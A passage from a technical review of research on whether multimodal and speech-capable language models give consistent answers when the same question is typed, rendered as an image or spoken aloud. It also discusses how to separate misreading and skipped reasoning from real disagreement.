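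The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose questions for which the pictures mattered and made sense. They kept a question only if the model answered the original correctly, failed when they deleted the words, and succeeded again when they replaced each picture with a caption.

All 42 models did worse with the pictures. Their scores fell by an average of 19.6 points, ranging from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. In a closer study of nine models, replacing a single phrase lowered scores by 13.5 points on average, and replacing more lowered them by around 20.

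Unlike the other tests, TokenSwap has controls that help explain the loss. Hua and colleagues first added plain white images to the original text. Accuracy changed by no more than one point in any of the nine models, so extra images alone don't explain the loss. They then replaced each phrase with an image of the written phrase, which accounted for only a small part of the loss in seven of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.4% with typed words, 97.6% with images of the words and 92.6% with pictures of the things themselves. The strongest models can read a word from pixels almost as well as from text, but they have more trouble working out what a picture stands for in the question.

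Some of that trouble is reasonable, because a picture of a bank robbery could stand for "robbery", "bank" or "crime". When two people had to choose the intended concept from four options, they got 92.0% and 89.2% of a sample of pictures right. If their errors were spread evenly, about a third of the questions would contain at least one picture that a person would misidentify. The true share is probably lower, because the errors clustered in technical subjects such as virology and because the models, unlike the people, could use the surrounding sentence as a clue.

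The size of the best models' losses also depends on which model the researchers used to filter the questions. When they used GPT-5-mini instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash's loss rose from 4.2 points to 7.7 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 5.7 to 8.1, but the ranking of the nine models they retested stayed the same.

Hua and colleagues also put their pictures into 73 arithmetic word problems, and the models whose performance fell most on the exam questions also fell most on these, with a correlation of 0.98 across nine models. However, across the eight models that appeared in both TokenSwap and SEAM, the performance gaps had a correlation of almost exactly zero, which counts against treating cross-modal consistency as a single trait. Eight models are too few to be sure, but a model that handles photographs well may handle diagrams badly, so passing one of these tests doesn't establish consistency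 in general.

### Reasoning and newer models

In TokenSwap, models trained to reason at length before answering lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. Reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger in other ways, so the fairest comparison is between two versions of the same model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-4B lost 10.9 points, compared with 18.4 for the ordinary version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the losses were 12.0 and 21.1.

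Telling an ordinary model to think step by step doesn't have this effect. It widened the gap by about three points for the 4B model and narrowed it by a similar amount for the 8B model. Scale doesn't help much either. Among open models without special reasoning training, ten times as much training computation was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller.

Training data seems to matter more. Hua and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2-VL-7B on the same instructions, one with plain text and the other with pictures in place of some words. The copy trained on plain text had a gap of 26.8 points, and the other had a gap of 16.7. A third copy without this extra training had a gap of 23.2, so training on text alone had made the model less consistent.

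The reasoning results affect how to read REST. Van Sprang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and switched off the extended reasoning of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, though they did ask every model to work step by step. These models might well have agreed with themselves more often at their normal settings. (The next section takes up the related problem of models that reason less when a question arrives as an image.)

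The newest models in the four tests are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all released before the second half of 2026. Both of the 2026 tests included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In VISTA-Bench, rendering the questions as images lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 69.5% to 57.8%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 81.9% to 80.3%. In TokenSwap, pictures lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 97.2% to 88.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 97.6% to 91.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop on rendered text suggests that this part of the problem is solvable, though GPT-5.2's larger drop shows that a recent, strong model doesn't necessarily solve it. Models have improved quickly since these tests, so the scores don't measure how current ones perform.

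### Moral and political judgements

REST, SEAM, VISTA-Bench and TokenSwap mostly test problem-solving. Their questions have right answers, and a model that gets one wrong in one format may have made a mistake in its working without holding a different belief. Even the moral questions in the exam set test knowledge, since they ask whether a described action is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. Few studies have compared text and image answers to questions of judgement that have no answer key.

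In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas presented as text and as images. Their software generates a dilemma, such as whether to sacrifice some people to save others, and draws it as a scene in the style of a sandbox video game, with the description printed in the picture. They gave six models each dilemma in three forms. In the first, the model read a short text. In the second, it described the picture, copied out the printed description, and then answered using only what it had written. In the third, it answered directly from the picture.

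The middle condition, the model's own written description, is useful because the scene contains more detail than the short text. A difference between the short text and the picture could therefore come from the extra detail or from the use of an image. A difference between the description and the picture is more likely to come from the image.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues varied how many lives an action would save and how many it would take. Given the dilemma as text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 when acting would save one life for every ten lost, and 0.6 when it would save ten for every one lost. Given pictures, its probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older model with little safety training, almost always refused to act when given text but almost always acted when given pictures. When models were given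 their own written descriptions of the pictures, most made decisions close to those they had made from text.

Under the working definition of belief, LLaVA's reversal is a clear failure. Llama's failure is easier to miss because its average willingness to act may have been similar in both forms, even though its sensitivity to the number of lives disappeared. A test that didn't vary the number of lives could have found near-perfect agreement between the two forms.

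Yang and colleagues draw an analogy with human psychology, suggesting that images trigger fast, intuitive moral judgement that overrides deliberation. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model that failed to use the numbers in the picture would show the same flat response. The researchers did check that each model's transcriptions were at least 95% similar to the printed text, but a transcription can pass that check with the one crucial number wrong. A model can also copy a number correctly when asked and then ignore it when deciding.

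When a dilemma set one moral value against another, most models gave more weight to care and loyalty after seeing the picture than after reading the short text. They also did so when they worked from their own written descriptions of the picture, so at least part of this shift probably came from the extra detail rather than from the picture itself. Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent in dilemmas about numbers of lives than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which gives some reason to expect newer models to be more consistent. But Yang and colleagues, who published in March 2026, tested none of the strongest models of that time.

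*MM-SCALE* (2026) and *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) also test moral judgment, but both pair a text with an image that supplies part of the story, so neither compares the same dilemma in two modalities.

An image can also change a judgement that has nothing to do with it. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how easily a word brings an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 7, sometimes showing them a picture that an image search had returned for the word. For words that people find hard to picture, Gemma 3's typical error grew from 1.7 points without a picture to 2.7 with one, and Qwen2.5-VL's grew from 1.6 to 2.3. The models tended to rate these words as easier to picture when a picture was present. Fifty people who rated words with the same kind of pictures showed no comparable loss of accuracy. The models apparently treated the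 picture as evidence about the word.

Political opinions would be easy to test in the same way. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) examines how the wording of the instructions, the language and a model's adopted persona shift its position on the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social views. A researcher could also vary modality by rendering each statement as a picture, as in REST. The render-equivalence rate would work unchanged, because it counts matching answers and needs no answer key. The noise floor would matter even more than for exam questions, because a model with no settled opinion may give different answers to the same typed statement.

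## Separating misreading and skipped reasoning from real disagreement

A model that answers "true" to a typed claim and "false" to a picture of the same claim may have misread the picture. It may also have read the picture correctly but skipped reasoning that it did for the typed version, reacted to how the text looked, or changed its answer by chance. Researchers have a check for each of these explanations, and a disagreement is good evidence about the model's beliefs only if the checks rule out all four.

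### Checking what the model read

The first check is to ask the model for a transcription, as REST does, and set aside any question it transcribes incorrectly. Misreading often explains little of the inconsistency. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B's transcriptions of passages rendered as images scored 99.97 and 99.56 out of 100 for overlap with the originals on two datasets. Models that could read the images this well still used them differently from the same passages given as text.

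Two-pass reading tests whether the model's transcription is good enough to answer from. In the first pass, the model only transcribes the picture. In the second, the researcher gives it that transcription as typed text, without the picture, and asks for the answer. If the model misread something important, the mistake should also spoil the answer in the second pass.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, used this method in the most detailed study so far of why models do worse with rendered text. They tested six open models and GPT-5.2 on seven benchmarks. Five were text-only sets that they rendered as images: exam questions (MMLU), school science (ARC), graduate-level science (GPQA), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and Python programming tasks (HumanEval). The other two used real documents, with questions about scientific papers (QASPER) and Wikipedia pages (SQuAD).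 The researchers compared five input modes:

- typed text only
- an image containing everything, including the instructions
- an image with typed instructions
- an image with instructions to transcribe it and then solve the problem in one response
- two-pass reading

InternVL3-8B solved 78.0% of the GSM8K problems as typed text and 42.5% as images. With two-pass reading it solved 87.9%, so it could extract what it needed from the images. That score is also about ten points higher than its score on typed text, which suggests that the second pass changes something besides the modality, perhaps the layout or the wording of the instructions.

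A poor result in the second pass is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the same problems directly from images but only 68.2% with two-pass reading, so the procedure itself must have caused errors. Pixtral-12B's score on the programming tasks fell from 47.6% directly from images to zero with two-pass reading. Sun and colleagues suggest that transcription loses the indentation and spacing that code depends on.

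Asking for the transcription and the solution in a single response is even less reliable. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on GSM8K from 94.9% to 66.4%, although the same model reached 96.1% in two passes. Van Sprang and colleagues also found that, on the new algebra puzzles, telling models to transcribe first cut InternVL3-2B's accuracy from 33.3% to 9.3% but raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's from 75.2% to 85.2%. They took these mixed results as further evidence that misreading isn't the main cause of inconsistency.

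Transcribing the puzzles first may have made both models more consistent, even though it made InternVL3-2B less accurate. InternVL3-2B solved 14.0% of the typed puzzles and Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 87.2%. Transcribing first moved each model towards its typed score, which meant a drop for InternVL3-2B and a gain for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. It doesn't always have this effect. GPT-4o-mini already did worse on pictured exam questions than on typed ones, and transcribing first lowered its score by about another five points.

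All these checks show only what a model can read when asked to transcribe, which may differ from what it takes in while solving a problem. They can rule out illegible pictures but can't prove that the model used every word.

### Checking how much the model reasoned

Sun and colleagues attribute most of the performance gap to skipped reasoning. They report that models' answers were 5 to 19 times shorter when the question was given as an image. The difference was larger still for Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K. Its answers averaged 121.5 words when the problems were given as text and 3.7 words when they were given as images, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 30.7%.

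One problem describes a hiker who has covered six miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average four miles per hour overall. Given the typed problem, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that the whole hike must take three hours, which leaves one hour for the last six miles, and correctly answered 6. Given the picture, it wrote only "12". The model may not have had any belief about the hiker's speed before calculating it, so this looks like a failure to work out the answer rather than a conflict between two beliefs.

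InternVL3-8B fits this account less well. Its GSM8K answers averaged 131 words for typed problems and 142 for pictured ones, yet its accuracy was 35 points lower on the pictured problems. Some of those words may not have been reasoning. On exam questions, its answers averaged 5 words for typed questions and 122 for pictured ones, where it often copied out the picture before answering. Researchers therefore need to read a sample of the responses as well as count the words.

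To compare modalities fairly, researchers should give the model the same instructions about reasoning in each one and check that it follows them. Comparing only responses of equal length would introduce a new bias, because models write more on problems they have difficulty with. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, averaged 521 words in its wrong answers to typed GSM8K problems and 94 words in its right answers.

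When Sun and colleagues added "Please think step-by-step" to the pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 30.7% to 87.0% and InternVL3-8B's from 42.5% to 70.6%. They didn't add the sentence to the typed problems, so the experiment shows that more reasoning helps with pictures but doesn't compare pictures and text under the same prompt. Pixtral-12B's results show why that comparison is needed. It solved 73.2% of the pictures with the added sentence. Without it, the model solved only 8.1% of the pictures and 3.8% of the typed problems, scores that would suggest it can't do arithmetic in either form.

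REST gave models the same instruction to reason step by step in every format. With that instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 84.4% of word problems shown as text and 82.1% shown as pictures. On a similar set in *Reading, Not Thinking*, it solved 19.5% as text and 24.8% as pictures. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite still scored 29 points lower with pictures than with text in REST. Either it followed the instruction less fully with pictures, or something other than skipped reasoning caused the gap. Comparing the lengths of its responses in the two formats would help show which.

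Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type, using categories that GPT-5.2 proposed and people reviewed. Calculation mistakes made up 11.1% of errors on typed questions and 16.7% on questions shown as images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They conclude that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact.

This is weaker evidence than the response lengths. The difference in calculation mistakes was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared errors within the same model and benchmark. Also, if a model makes twice as many mistakes and the same share of them are factual, it makes twice as many factual mistakes. Finally, the human and GPT-5.2 labels agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57), and factual and reasoning errors were the hardest to tell apart.

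### Training models to reason from pictures

If a model can solve a problem but skips the reasoning when the problem appears as a picture, training should be able to correct this without teaching the model anything new. Sun and colleagues tested this with self-distillation, which trains a model on its own output. They gave each model training questions as text and kept the worked solutions that ended in the right answer. They then trained the model to produce each solution when shown a picture of its question. The training changed only a small set of parameters added to the language backbone and left the vision encoder fixed. One run used about 7,000 questions and took two to three hours on a single processor.

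After training on GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 92.7% on test problems shown as images, and from 93.6% to 94.1% on those given as text. InternVL3-8B's gap between the two formats shrank from 35.5 points to 0.2.

These figures measure accuracy, but they are extreme enough to put limits on agreement. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on typed and pictured problems differed by 62.8 points, so its answers can't have matched on more than 37.2% of them. After training, its accuracies were 94.1% and 92.7%, so it must have answered at least 86.8% of the problems correctly in both formats, and its answers matched on at least that many.

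Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. After training only on word problems, InternVL3-8B improved from 33.9% to 68.0% on exam questions shown as images and from 59.8% to 75.2% on those given as text. It had therefore learned to reason more in general as well as to treat images like text.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, though. After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on exam questions, the gap between its accuracy on typed questions and its accuracy with pictures fell from 7.4 points to 0.5 on questions of that kind. Its accuracy with pictures rose by only 0.7 points, so nearly all of the narrowing came from doing worse on typed questions.

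The success on GSM8K is strong evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B already had the arithmetic it needed and could read the problems well enough to apply it. It is less decisive evidence about why the model had skipped the reasoning. When Sun and colleagues trained the vision encoder but not the language backbone, accuracy with pictures still rose to 85.3%, so the form in which pictures reach the backbone also affects whether the model reasons. They acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the possible mechanisms, and they ran self-distillation on only two models, once per configuration.

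### Varying fonts and resolution

A disagreement that appears in one font and vanishes in another is due more to that font than to images in general. To find such cases, a researcher can render each question in several legible styles and compare the model's answer to each image separately with its answer to the typed version.

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could shift accuracy by tens of percentage points. They say this contradicts REST, by van Sprang and colleagues, in which accuracy barely varied across fonts. They explain the difference by saying that they measured accuracy, while van Sprang and colleagues measured agreement.

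That explanation doesn't work, because agreement varied more across fonts than accuracy did. REST+ reports that on questions GPT-5-mini had transcribed correctly, its accuracy ranged from 85.2% to 87.0% across three fonts, while the share of questions on which all its answers matched ranged from 76.4% to 82.0%.

Font choice explains the conflict better. The large losses in *Reading, Not Thinking* came from Priestacy, a font that imitates handwriting. A monospaced font and white text on black did little harm. REST+ used two standard fonts and a cursive one, all checked for legibility even at the lowest resolution. The two studies are compatible if ordinary fonts have little effect on accuracy and unusual ones have a large effect. A test of belief should therefore use ordinary fonts, with unusual ones kept for testing whether a model can handle scanned letters.

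Even handwriting may not cause many misreadings. In a check of 300 items, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B got between 0.9% and 6.1% of words wrong when they transcribed the Priestacy pictures, and they were not significantly more likely to answer incorrectly on the items they transcribed worse. But a low word error rate can hide an important mistake, since one wrong digit in a 50-word problem is an error rate of only 2%.

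Image resolution matters mainly below a threshold. On the school science questions, most models kept their accuracy when Sun and colleagues halved the resolution, but lost it quickly at lower resolutions. InternVL3.5-8B, which has a component that adjusts its processing to an image's resolution, showed no such drop.

Images of plain black type on a white canvas are unusual, so the researchers also tested real documents. All six models they tested on scientific papers did better with images of the PDF pages than with the typed text. GPT-5.2 answered 51.9% of questions correctly from the text and 77.3% from the pages. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because models see many such documents in training. Familiarity can explain only part of GPT-5.2's improvement, because the model still scored 70.9% when the researchers rendered the papers' text as plain images. Something about the long typed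 version must have lowered its score.

The Wikipedia results were less favourable to images. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, scored 95.0% with typed passages and 85.5% with screenshots. But the wording of some pages had changed since the benchmark's creators copied the passages, so the screenshots and typed passages didn't always have the same content. When the researchers rendered the original passages as images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored at least 95%. Real documents make a test more realistic but make it harder to keep the content equal. A 25-point gap between images and text is equally inconsistent whichever format scores higher.

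### Sorting the 28 disagreements

In the invented example from earlier, a model gave different answers to the typed and pictured versions of 28 claims out of 200. The researcher has the model transcribe all 200 pictures and finds four transcriptions with an error that changes the claim, such as a missing "not". All four claims are among the 28. Removing them leaves 24 disagreements on 196 claims, or 12.2%.

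Next, the researcher reruns both versions of every claim with the same instruction to reason step by step, and checks that the responses are about equally long. Six of the disagreements disappear and no new ones appear. The other 18 persist across several ordinary fonts and two resolutions.

| | Disagreements | Claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 28 | 200 | 14.0% |
| Without misread claims | 24 | 196 | 12.2% |
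| With equal reasoning | 18 | 196 | 9.2% |
| Noise floor | 10 | 200 | 5.0% |

The noise floor comes from the original test, so the researcher should measure it again under the new instructions, because longer reasoning can make answers more or less stable. If it stays at 5% for both typed text and images, chance variation would account for about ten of the 18 disagreements, and the change of modality might explain the other eight or so.

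Even those eight may be due to chance. A difference as large as that between 18 in 196 and 10 in 200 would arise by chance about one time in ten, on a simple test that treats the two sets of answers as independent. If the image floor were 15%, the higher figure considered earlier, none of the eight would be left to explain.

The totals also don't show which claims are the real conflicts. To find them, the researcher has to ask the model about each of the 18 again, perhaps 20 times in each modality, and count only the new answers. If the model calls a claim true in 19 of 20 runs when it is typed and 2 of 20 when it is shown in an image, its answers are stable within each modality but conflict between them, which is the clearest behavioural sign that it doesn't have one belief about the claim. If the counts are 11 and 9, the model has no settled belief about the claim in either modality.

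Six of the 28 disagreements vanished once the model reasoned equally about both versions, so they are not evidence of conflicting beliefs. They are still a problem for anyone who uses the model at its ordinary settings, where all 28 occur. A study should therefore report the original rate of 14.0% as a measure of reliability, and the 9.2% rate with its noise floor as evidence about belief.

A stable conflict also doesn't show what the model has stored. The model might have learned two incompatible versions of a fact, or it might have learned one version that it retrieves when given typed words but not pictures of the same words. Either would produce the same 19 and 2, so telling them apart requires looking at the model's hidden states.

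## Comparing answers to text, speech and other sounds

A recording of someone reading a question aloud contains the same words as the typed question, so researchers can match speech to text almost as closely as they match text rendered as an image. Other sounds, such as a violin playing, contain no words, so researchers can only match them to text more loosely. Models handle the two kinds of sound very differently, and a single score for "audio" hides the difference.

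### Spoken and typed questions

Hsu, Tian and colleagues found in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) that Qwen2.5-Omni, an omni model from 2025, answered 72.7% of a set of reasoning questions correctly when given them as text and 59.9% when given them as speech. The questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models. VoiceBench, a test for voice assistants, turns 1,000 of them into synthetic speech, 250 from each of four tasks. Each of these questions has two possible answers.

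A second run, which allowed longer answers, gave these results for each task:

| Qwen2.5-Omni | Typed | Spoken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right order of adjectives | 75.2% | 72.0% | 3.2 |
| Following directions | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.0 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 64.8% | 56.8% | 8.0 |
| Working out who tells the truth | 89.6% | 52.0% | 37.6 |

The truth-telling task accounts for more than three quarters of the overall difference. Its questions are yes-or-no, so 52.0% is close to chance.

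Models lose much less accuracy when spoken questions mainly need knowledge. On exam questions read aloud, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 70.2%, compared with 73.5% for the typed versions. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) similarly reports that the same model's average gap grew from 3.1 points on ordinary tests to 19.7 on tests that need more reasoning. Some models in REST showed the same contrast between text and images.

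Qwen2-Audio, an older model, doesn't fit the pattern. It lost 43.1 points on the exam questions but only 2.2 on the reasoning questions. Its reasoning score was already low in text, at 42.3% on a sample of 300, so it had little room to fall. That score was low partly because the scoring program couldn't read the format of many of the model's answers.

Mishearing seems to explain only part of Qwen2.5-Omni's gap. The recordings were clear enough for Whisper, a separate speech-recognition program, to get fewer than 5% of the words wrong. When Hsu and colleagues transcribed the reasoning questions and gave the model the transcripts, it scored 67.4%, closing more than half of the gap. On the exam questions, it scored 59.2% with transcripts, 11 points lower than with audio. As with two-pass reading of images, the transcript may lose some of the layout, such as the breaks between a question and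 its options.

Hsu and colleagues also compared the model's answers question by question, this time giving it identical instructions for text and speech. It got 508 of the 1,000 questions right in both forms, 233 right only as text, 107 right only as speech and 152 wrong in both. Its answers therefore matched on 66.0% of questions, or possibly slightly fewer, because an unreadable answer counts as wrong. If errors in the two forms were independent, 55.5% would have matched, so kappa is only about 0.24. Speech also doesn't simply remove some of the model's ability, since the model got 107 questions right only as speech.

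The study has no noise floor, but one of its experiments can serve as one. Hsu and colleagues played the recordings 1.2 times as fast, without changing any words. This corrected the answers to 113 of the 233 questions that had been answered correctly only as text. Overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 percentage points, or 22 questions, so the faster recordings must have made at least 91 previously correct answers wrong. The change in speed therefore switched at least 204 of 1,000 answers between right and wrong, compared with 340 for the change from text to speech.

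If the noise floor is 20.4% for speech and answers to text never vary, the two floors average about 10%, and the change of modality would account for roughly 24 of the 34 points of disagreement. That is still a large effect, but it fits a model whose answers to speech are unsteady better than one that consistently gives different answers to speech.

Scores in the high fifties on this test also deserve some suspicion. According to *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), always giving the most common answer scores 53.7%. The speech model C-Gate scored 57.9% when its prompt contained the written question as well as the recording, and about 55% when the researchers replaced the recording with other audio, so the spoken question contributed almost nothing. Qwen2.5-Omni's 59.9% is similarly weak evidence that it reasoned from the recording.

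### Keeping track of who said what

One of the truth-telling questions begins "Alexis tells the truth. Shenna says Alexis tells the truth." It continues in the same way through Yolanda, Ka and Inga, and ends by asking whether Inga tells the truth. The answer is yes, but a model can work that out only by keeping track of which person made which claim. Researchers call this entity binding.

*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that speech disrupts this step. A speech encoder shortens a recording by merging neighbouring slices of sound. The paper suggests that this preserves the general meaning but blurs the boundaries between words, so the model loses the link between a person and a claim.

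To test the idea, they told models to list everyone mentioned, write down each person's claim and then work through the claims in order. On spoken questions, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 69.2% and Phi-4-Multimodal's from 50.8% to 75.2%. Simply allowing longer answers made almost no difference to either model's results on them.

In the question about Inga, Qwen2.5-Omni first answered "No". With the new instructions, it misheard Ka as "Cass" and Inga as "Ignatia", but it used the wrong names consistently and reached the right answer. Hsu and colleagues also replaced all the names in the typed questions with random strings. This lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points, so odd names alone can't explain the failure with speech. However, each person almost certainly kept the same string throughout, because the model could hardly have scored 86.0% otherwise. The test therefore doesn't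 cover a model that hears one name in two different ways.

The improvement is good evidence that both models had reasoning ability that spoken questions didn't bring out, but weaker evidence for the entity-binding explanation in particular. Without the special instructions, 97% of Phi-4's answers to spoken questions were under 30 characters, although it wrote out its full reasoning for typed ones. That looks like the skipped reasoning that Sun and colleagues found with pictures of text. When the researchers tested parts of the instructions separately on Qwen2.5-Omni, telling it to reason step by step brought accuracy to 59.2% and telling it to list the people brought it to 62.0%, a difference of seven questions out of 250. None of the experiments varied how much the encoder merges, which would test the proposed cause directly.

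The comparison also changes when typed questions get the same instructions. Qwen2.5-Omni then solved 95.6% of the typed truth-telling questions, so its gap on that task shrank only from 34.0 points to 26.4, while Phi-4's gap shrank from 40.8 points to 12.0.

For the other three tasks, Hsu and colleagues wrote instructions suited to each one that had models write out their reasoning step by step. Overall, across all four tasks, these instructions raised accuracy for both text and speech, but they widened Qwen2.5-Omni's gap between the two from 7.1 points to 15.9. On the order of adjectives, its text score rose from 72.0% to 83.2% while its speech score fell from 73.2% to 62.4%.

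### When tone of voice carries the answer

The advantage shifts from text to audio when the answer depends on how someone speaks. MMSU, a test of spoken language understanding, includes questions about stress, intonation, pauses and emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 80.1% of the test's reasoning questions correctly from the recordings and 49.0% from text alone. Phi-4 scored 71.9% with the recordings and 47.5% with text. Listing people and their claims did not improve results here.

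This reversal isn't cross-modal inconsistency, because the text leaves out the tone that the answer depends on. A model with consistent beliefs should do better with the recording. The size of the difference is less certain, because Hsu and colleagues found that part of the advantage for speech came from how the models formatted their answers.

Commercial voice assistants may use tone less than these scores suggest. In "Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen", Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested four systems, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. The linguist Mark Liberman took a similar view in a blog post about their work, *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026).

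### Voice assistants and text models

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a far larger gap with VERA, a test of 2,931 spoken questions described in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*. They adapted the questions from five existing sets, which cover competition mathematics, web research, graduate-level science, long documents and simple facts. The best text model averaged 54.0% across the five sets, while OpenAI's GPT-realtime, the best of the ordinary voice models, averaged 11.3%. In mathematics, OpenAI's text model GPT-5 scored 74.8% and GPT-realtime scored 6.1%.

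These numbers come from different models under different time limits, so they can't show that one model contradicts itself. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that VERA is not a controlled experiment. They used text models built for accuracy as the reference because a voice model given typed questions would still favour speed. But this means comparing GPT-5 with GPT-realtime, which differ in much more than modality. Of the two, only GPT-5 could search the web.

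Other results from the test give a sense of how much this matters:

| | Mathematics | Simple facts | Average of five sets | Seconds to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (text) | 63.5% | 49.5% | 54.0% | 35.9 |
| GPT-5, low effort (text) | 74.8% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o (text) | 10.4% | 37.5% | 16.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-realtime (voice) | 6.1% | 27.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 |
| LiveAnswer (voice, with GPT-5) | 59.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 10.5 |

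In mathematics, GPT-5 scored 68.7 points higher than GPT-realtime, while GPT-4o, an older text model that responds quickly, scored only 4.3 points higher. GPT-4o may not be the right model to compare with GPT-realtime either, and its score is so low that the gap could not have been large. But the choice of text model clearly affects the mathematics results more than the choice between text and voice. The 10-point difference on simple facts is harder to dismiss, because answering those questions takes little thinking.

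Results from LiveAnswer, a system that Lin and colleagues built, support the same conclusion. It converts the spoken question to text, uses GPT-5 to work out the answer, and uses a second language model to turn GPT-5's reasoning into speech. It scored 59.1% in mathematics, so using GPT-5 removed most of the gap. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 15.7 points to the second model, which sometimes introduced contradictions when it rephrased the reasoning. On the long-document questions, which require an exact string of text, the system scored 0.2%.

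Lin and colleagues also concluded that longer reasoning doesn't help voice models. Their evidence came from one open model, Audio Flamingo 3, which took six times as long in its thinking mode and scored slightly lower. Results from newer systems contradict this. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed GPT-Realtime-2 at 71.8% on spoken reasoning questions at its minimal reasoning setting and 96.6% at its high setting. It began speaking after about 1.1 seconds at both settings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live improved from 71.3% to 96.6%, though its delay grew from about one second to three.

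The leaderboard uses Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken questions that also comes from BIG-Bench Hard and is easier than competition mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*, which introduced the test, reported that GPT-4o scored 92% on a text-only version and significantly lower when the questions were spoken. On the current leaderboard, Gemini 4 Live scores 98.3% and starts speaking after 0.39 seconds, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy that VERA found in 2025 has largely disappeared for questions of this difficulty.

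Scores this high also limit how often a model's text and speech answers can differ. The leaderboard has no typed scores, but if Gemini 4 Live got 95% of the typed questions right, its text and speech answers would have to match on at least 93.3% of them. Only some new models score this high. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus scores 98.7%, while the smaller Qwen3.5 Omni Flash scores 59.0%.

### Text, images and sounds together

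XModBench, the test by Wang and colleagues in which models match barking with a picture of a dog, covers all three modalities. Each item has a question part, such as a recording, and four possible matches. The question part is in one modality and the options are in another, which gives six pairings. Each of the 10,220 items appears in all six pairings, for a total of 61,320 questions.

| Question part → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
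|---|---|---|---|
| Image → text | 88.6% | 76.3% | 95.6% |
| Text → image | 79.8% | 59.6% | 91.8% |
| Audio → text | 71.0% | 62.0% | 92.4% |
| Text → audio | 64.4% | 55.4% | 91.1% |
| Image → audio | 60.8% | 50.5% | 86.4% |
| Audio → image | 58.9% | 48.0% | 91.5% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 11.7 | 10.1 | 3.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model that Wang and colleagues tested, but its accuracy varied about four times as much across the pairings as people's did. In one example, it matched a recording of a didgeridoo to the right word but not to the right picture.

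A model can have a small spread and still perform poorly. The omni model PandaGPT had a spread of only 0.5 because it scored about 25% in every pairing, the score expected from guessing.

Wang and colleagues use two further measures. Modality disparity estimates the cost of replacing one modality with another while the rest of the question stays the same. To compare audio with text, they replace text with audio once in the options and once in the question part, and add the changes in accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this gives

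(60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8) = −27.8 − 20.9 = −48.7

The first bracket keeps an image as the question part and changes the options from text to audio. The second keeps images as the options and makes the same change to the question part. The result is the sum of these two changes, so the average loss from using audio instead of text is half of it, about 24 points. The same calculation gives −33.0 for audio instead of images and −15.7 for images instead of text.

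Directional imbalance is the difference in accuracy when the question part and the options swap modalities. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.6% when it matched an image to written options and 79.8% when it matched a text to images, a difference of 8.8 points. For Qwen2.5-Omni the difference was almost 17 points. Some imbalance is expected because choosing among images requires interpreting four pictures correctly instead of one. People also scored 3.8 points lower when matching a text to images.

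Accuracy falls with audio mostly when the sounds are not speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched spoken words to the correct text 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.5% for words in an image. It named the musical instrument correctly in 97.2% of pictures but only 47.8% of recordings. People recognised objects, activities and scenes 92.9% of the time from both images and recordings, so ambiguous recordings are unlikely to be the main cause of the lower accuracy with audio.

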